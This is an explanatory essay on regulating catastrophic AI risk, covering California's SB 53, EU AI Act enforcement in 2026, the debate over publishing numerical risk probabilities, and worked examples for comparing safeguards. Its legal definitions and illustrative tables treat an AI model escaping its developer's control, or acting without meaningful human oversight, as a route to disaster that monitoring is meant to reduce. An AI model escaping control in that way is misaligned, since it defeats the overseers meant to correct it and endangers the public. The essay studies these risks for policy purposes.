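### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's Senate Bill 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The full text, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to either of two harms. One is the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, and the other is more than $1 billion of property damage. (Jackson and colleagues'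 summary of the law leaves out serious injury.) The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escapes the control of its developer or user

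SB 53 specifies the size of the harm but not its probability, so the definition doesn't settle whether a 1 in 10,000 chance of 51 deaths is "material". Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* contrasts this wording with New York's RAISE bill as it then stood, which required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. That standard was narrower but also gave no numerical threshold for probability. SB 53 also seems to exclude gradual disempowerment, in which people hand over decisions one at a time, because it requires a single incident.

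Developers with yearly revenues above $500 million must publish and follow a framework that describes how they define and assess their own danger thresholds. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results. They must also regularly send the state summaries of any risk assessments for models they use internally. Each violation can cost up to $1 million, which is small for companies of this size.

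### Enforcement at the end of 2026

The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine companies for breaking them since 2 August 2026. An amendment in July 2026 delayed the rules for "high-risk" uses such as recruitment, but Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) treats the general-purpose duties as already in force. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

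The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that same month. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) gives the date as 24 August, and *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (Mondaq) gives it as 29 August. Some requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and post-release monitoring, while others concerned copyright and training data. If the answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate a model itself. By late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

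The EU AI Office has started to clarify how companies may calculate risk. "Marginal risk" clauses in some company policies let a developer count only the risk its model adds to what rivals' models already pose. If ten companies release equally dangerous models, each could truthfully claim that its own adds very little. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, a German trade report, says the Office will accept such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence.

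Companies still decide much for themselves, and GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that they use different methods, baselines and reporting formats, which makes their evaluations of biological risk hard to compare. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027, and annually after that, whether to update the definitions of the models and developers that the law covers. It doesn't have to review the definition of catastrophic risk.

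### What a number would add to "very low"

Developers' risk reports have described the danger from a model's own misaligned behaviour in words such as "low" or "very low", and neither the Code nor SB 53 requires developers to publish a probability. People interpret such words very differently. When 23 NATO officers assigned percentages to common expressions of likelihood, their answers for the same phrase varied widely.

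The difference matters most when someone has to add up the risks from many models. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow these rules. Suppose ten companies each release five models, the risks are independent, and every company truthfully calls each model's risk "very low". If "very low" means 1 in 100,000, the chance that at least one of the 50 models causes a catastrophe is 0.05%. If it means 1 in 1,000, the chance is about 5%, and a regulator who sees only the words can't tell which figure applies.

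It would also be easier to hold a company to a published number. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. If a company's internal estimate were 2%, it would presumably be easier to show that a published estimate of 0.1% contradicted it than that the word "low" did.

A numerical limit wouldn't make the estimates more accurate, and it would give companies a target. If the limit is 0.1% and a model that multiplies six probabilities gives 0.3%, lowering each probability by 17% is enough to pass. Few outsiders could prove that any one of those changes was unreasonable. Readers can also misjudge numbers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself a techno-optimist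 because her p(doom) was only 15%.

### The argument from public justification

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using these probabilities at all. They don't mind researchers forecasting extinction, and they accept that such forecasts may help private companies.

1. A state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.
2. Restrictions on AI are costly, and some people would pay much more than others. Limits on the open release of models, for example, would mainly hurt the people and companies that benefit from open models.
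3. A government that restricts AI because of a probability must therefore be able to explain that probability to the public, and the explanation has to come from the forecaster.
4. A forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, a theory or a good record on similar questions. None of these is available for extinction caused by AI.
5. Governments should therefore not base restrictions on these probabilities.

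The argument is about legitimacy as well as accuracy. Even if a 10% risk estimate were correct, a government that couldn't explain it would have no good way to justify ordering a company to stop. Narayanan and Kapoor compare such figures to an unexplained 80% forecast that aliens will land within ten years, which nobody would accept as a basis for policy.

They also worry about what happens when officials put these figures into a cost-benefit analysis. With eight billion lives at stake, even a 0.01% risk means 800,000 expected deaths, enough to justify drastic measures. Lowering the estimate from 1% to 0.01% would therefore still leave a case for drastic action, so that case depends heavily on whether there is any good reason to believe such estimates.

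Risk models partly meet this objection, because anyone can read Carlsmith's reasons and dispute them. But his reviewers did dispute them, and their overall estimates differed by a factor of more than three million. Making the reasons public therefore doesn't make them hard to reject. If the standard is that no reasonable person could reject them, no current model of AI catastrophe comes close to meeting it.

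That standard seems too strict for some decisions. Early in an epidemic, a government may have to order a quarantine while experts still disagree about how the disease spreads. Most people would want the government to explain its reasoning and to lift the order if the reasoning turned out to be wrong, but not to wait until all reasonable people agreed.

Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that suit a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. They would also let governments use forecasts of AI's performance or economic effects when the stakes are lower. They oppose restrictions on AI development, which they think are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction.

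### Replies to the argument

A product manager at Metaculus, writing in a personal capacity, replied that people who avoid probabilities still make forecasts, but vaguer ones, such as calling a risk "negligible". The manager also gave the example of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which began on 24 February 2022. The Metaculus community put the chance of an invasion at 34% in mid-December, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while some news outlets published articles predicting that Russia wouldn't invade.

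This is a single success, chosen after the outcome was known. It shows that a forecast of a one-off political event can be useful, but Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that forecasting works for geopolitics. The question was also settled within three months, and forecasters could follow the build-up of Russian troops.

Another of the product manager's examples is better, partly because it contains a mistake. In it, someone estimates the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million, gives a 1% chance to a huge AI-enabled cyberattack, and would raise the estimate to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These figures are inconsistent. A 1% chance of raising the estimate to one in a thousand implies a current risk of at least 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the person's stated estimate. Nobody could have found this mistake if the person had used the words "negligible",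 "unlikely" and "more concerned" instead of numbers.

In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a reply to Cowen, Scott Alexander criticizes a different inference, that AI will be fine because nobody has any idea what it will do. His example is an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. Nobody would know what was going to happen, but that wouldn't be a reason to feel safe. Listing a hundred possible outcomes, only one of which is that the aliens kill everyone, wouldn't show that the risk is 1%, because the outcomes needn't be equally likely and anyone could lower the figure by adding more of them to the list.

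Alexander's own rule, that someone who knows nothing should say 50%, has a similar flaw. That person would have to give 50% to extinction by engineered disease, 50% to extinction by other means and 50% to survival, which adds up to 150%. His main point still holds without this rule, because ignorance is no more a reason to expect safety than to expect disaster.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people who want restrictions must justify the risk estimates they rely on, so they deliberately set aside the ways forecasters might underestimate the risk. They don't argue that uncertainty makes AI safe. Their claim that restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction is itself a forecast, and it rests on no more past cases than the forecasts they criticise. A reader commenting under the essay made this point and added that a good policy should also help if the risk turns out to be high.

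A decision not to regulate can rest on an implicit estimate too. Suppose a rule would cost $2 billion and halve the chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The rule is worth its cost if the chance of the disaster is above 0.4%, because halving a 0.4% chance of losing $1 trillion saves an average of $2 billion. An official who rejects the rule as too expensive is assuming that the chance is lower than 0.4%, or that the rule would cut it by less than half.

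An official could also reject it because the state has no right to impose it on such weak evidence. Courts likewise acquit defendants who are probably guilty, because punishing someone requires strong proof. Narayanan and Kapoor are right about who has to provide the evidence if restricting AI is like punishment, but if a restriction is more like requiring a factory to fit a fire alarm, a modest and well-explained risk should be enough to justify it.

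Their argument is therefore strongest against a ban on AI development and much weaker against a duty to test models and publish the results. SB 53 mostly imposes duties to test and publish. The EU's Code goes further by requiring companies that follow it to hold back any model whose risk they find unacceptable. The Code relies on each company's own assessment of that risk, not on a p(doom) from a survey.

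### Choosing between safeguards

Ranking safeguards requires the least accuracy. Two invented models of the risk of a disaster over ten years illustrate this. In both, the three routes to disaster don't overlap, so their probabilities can be added. Monitoring AI agents would halve the risk of an AI escaping control, screening DNA orders would halve the risk of an engineered disease, and faster accident reporting would cut every risk by a tenth. All three safeguards cost the same.

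| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| AI escapes control | 6% | 0.5% |
| Engineered disease | 3% | 0.4% |
| Cyberattack on infrastructure | 1% | 0.1% |
| **Total risk** | **10%** | **1%** |
| Reduction from monitoring | 3 points | 0.25 points |
| Reduction from screening | 1.5 points | 0.2 points |
| Reduction from faster reporting | 1 point | 0.1 points |

The two models' totals differ tenfold, but monitoring ranks first in both, screening second and reporting third. The rankings could also have differed, since screening would have ranked first in the second model if its estimates had been 0.4% for escape and 0.5% for disease.

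Deciding whether to buy the best safeguard is harder. Suppose monitoring costs $10 billion and the disaster would cost $1 trillion. Monitoring is well worth buying under the first model, where it prevents an expected loss of $30 billion, but not under the second, where it prevents an expected loss of only $2.5 billion.

The same numbers show that the chance of an AI escaping is the unknown that matters most for this decision. Monitoring is worth its price if that chance is above 2%, and one model puts it above 2% while the other puts it below. Research into escape could therefore change the decision, but research into cyberattacks couldn't. The official can learn this without knowing the right probability, as long as the modellers give ranges that reflect how uncertain they are. If every modeller had been too confident and put the chance of escape between 3% and 8%, the official would have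 seen no reason to investigate it.

### Setting limits and approving releases

Governments need a risk model to tell whether a company has stayed within a risk limit, but not to decide how much risk to accept, which is a question of values. Suppose the limit is a 1% chance of disaster and a company estimates 0.5%. If that estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.05% to 5%. To be reasonably sure of meeting the limit, the company would need an estimate below 0.1%. The Code's safety margin is supposed to allow for such errors, but the Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be.

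Jackson and colleagues suggest that different uses may need different models. A model for enforcing a limit should be clearest about cases near the limit and may need cautious assumptions that produce an upper bound. A model for comparing safeguards should represent the causes of harm accurately, and a lower bound may be enough.

Many existing models may provide only lower bounds on the total risk, because they omit some scenarios. An omitted scenario can't reduce the total, since no probability is below zero. Suppose a model covers nine scenarios that don't overlap, and their probabilities add up to 0.3%. The total risk is at least 0.3%, but it could be 0.4% or 4%, depending on what the modellers left out. Jackson and colleagues note that nobody has an objective test for whether a list of scenarios is long enough, even in cybersecurity, where researchers have catalogued attacks for years.

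With a limit of 1%, a partial model can justify refusing a release but not approving one. If the nine scenarios add up to 1.5%, the estimated risk exceeds the limit regardless of what the modellers omitted. If they add up to 0.3%, the omitted scenarios could still bring the total above 1%.

This reasoning assumes that the figures for the listed scenarios are right, and they could be too high. SaferAI's cyber models, for example, leave out what defenders do and assume that attackers can get around an AI's safeguards. A partial model with pessimistic inputs may overestimate the total risk, so if a regulator refuses a release, the company should be able to challenge the inputs.

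Omissions can also distort a ranking of safeguards. Suppose the first model in the table omitted a route to disaster with a 5% probability, and faster reporting of accidents would halve it. Reporting would then reduce the total by 3.5 points instead of 1, and would rank above monitoring. This is plausible because general measures such as reporting are the most likely to help against dangers that nobody has listed. But choosing the second-best safeguard usually wastes some money and time, so it is a less serious mistake than approving a dangerous AI model, which could be impossible to undo.

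To approve a release, a regulator needs evidence that covers unforeseen scenarios as well as known ones. The best such evidence would be tests showing that the model is too weak to cause a disaster by any route. This evidence will be harder to obtain as models improve.
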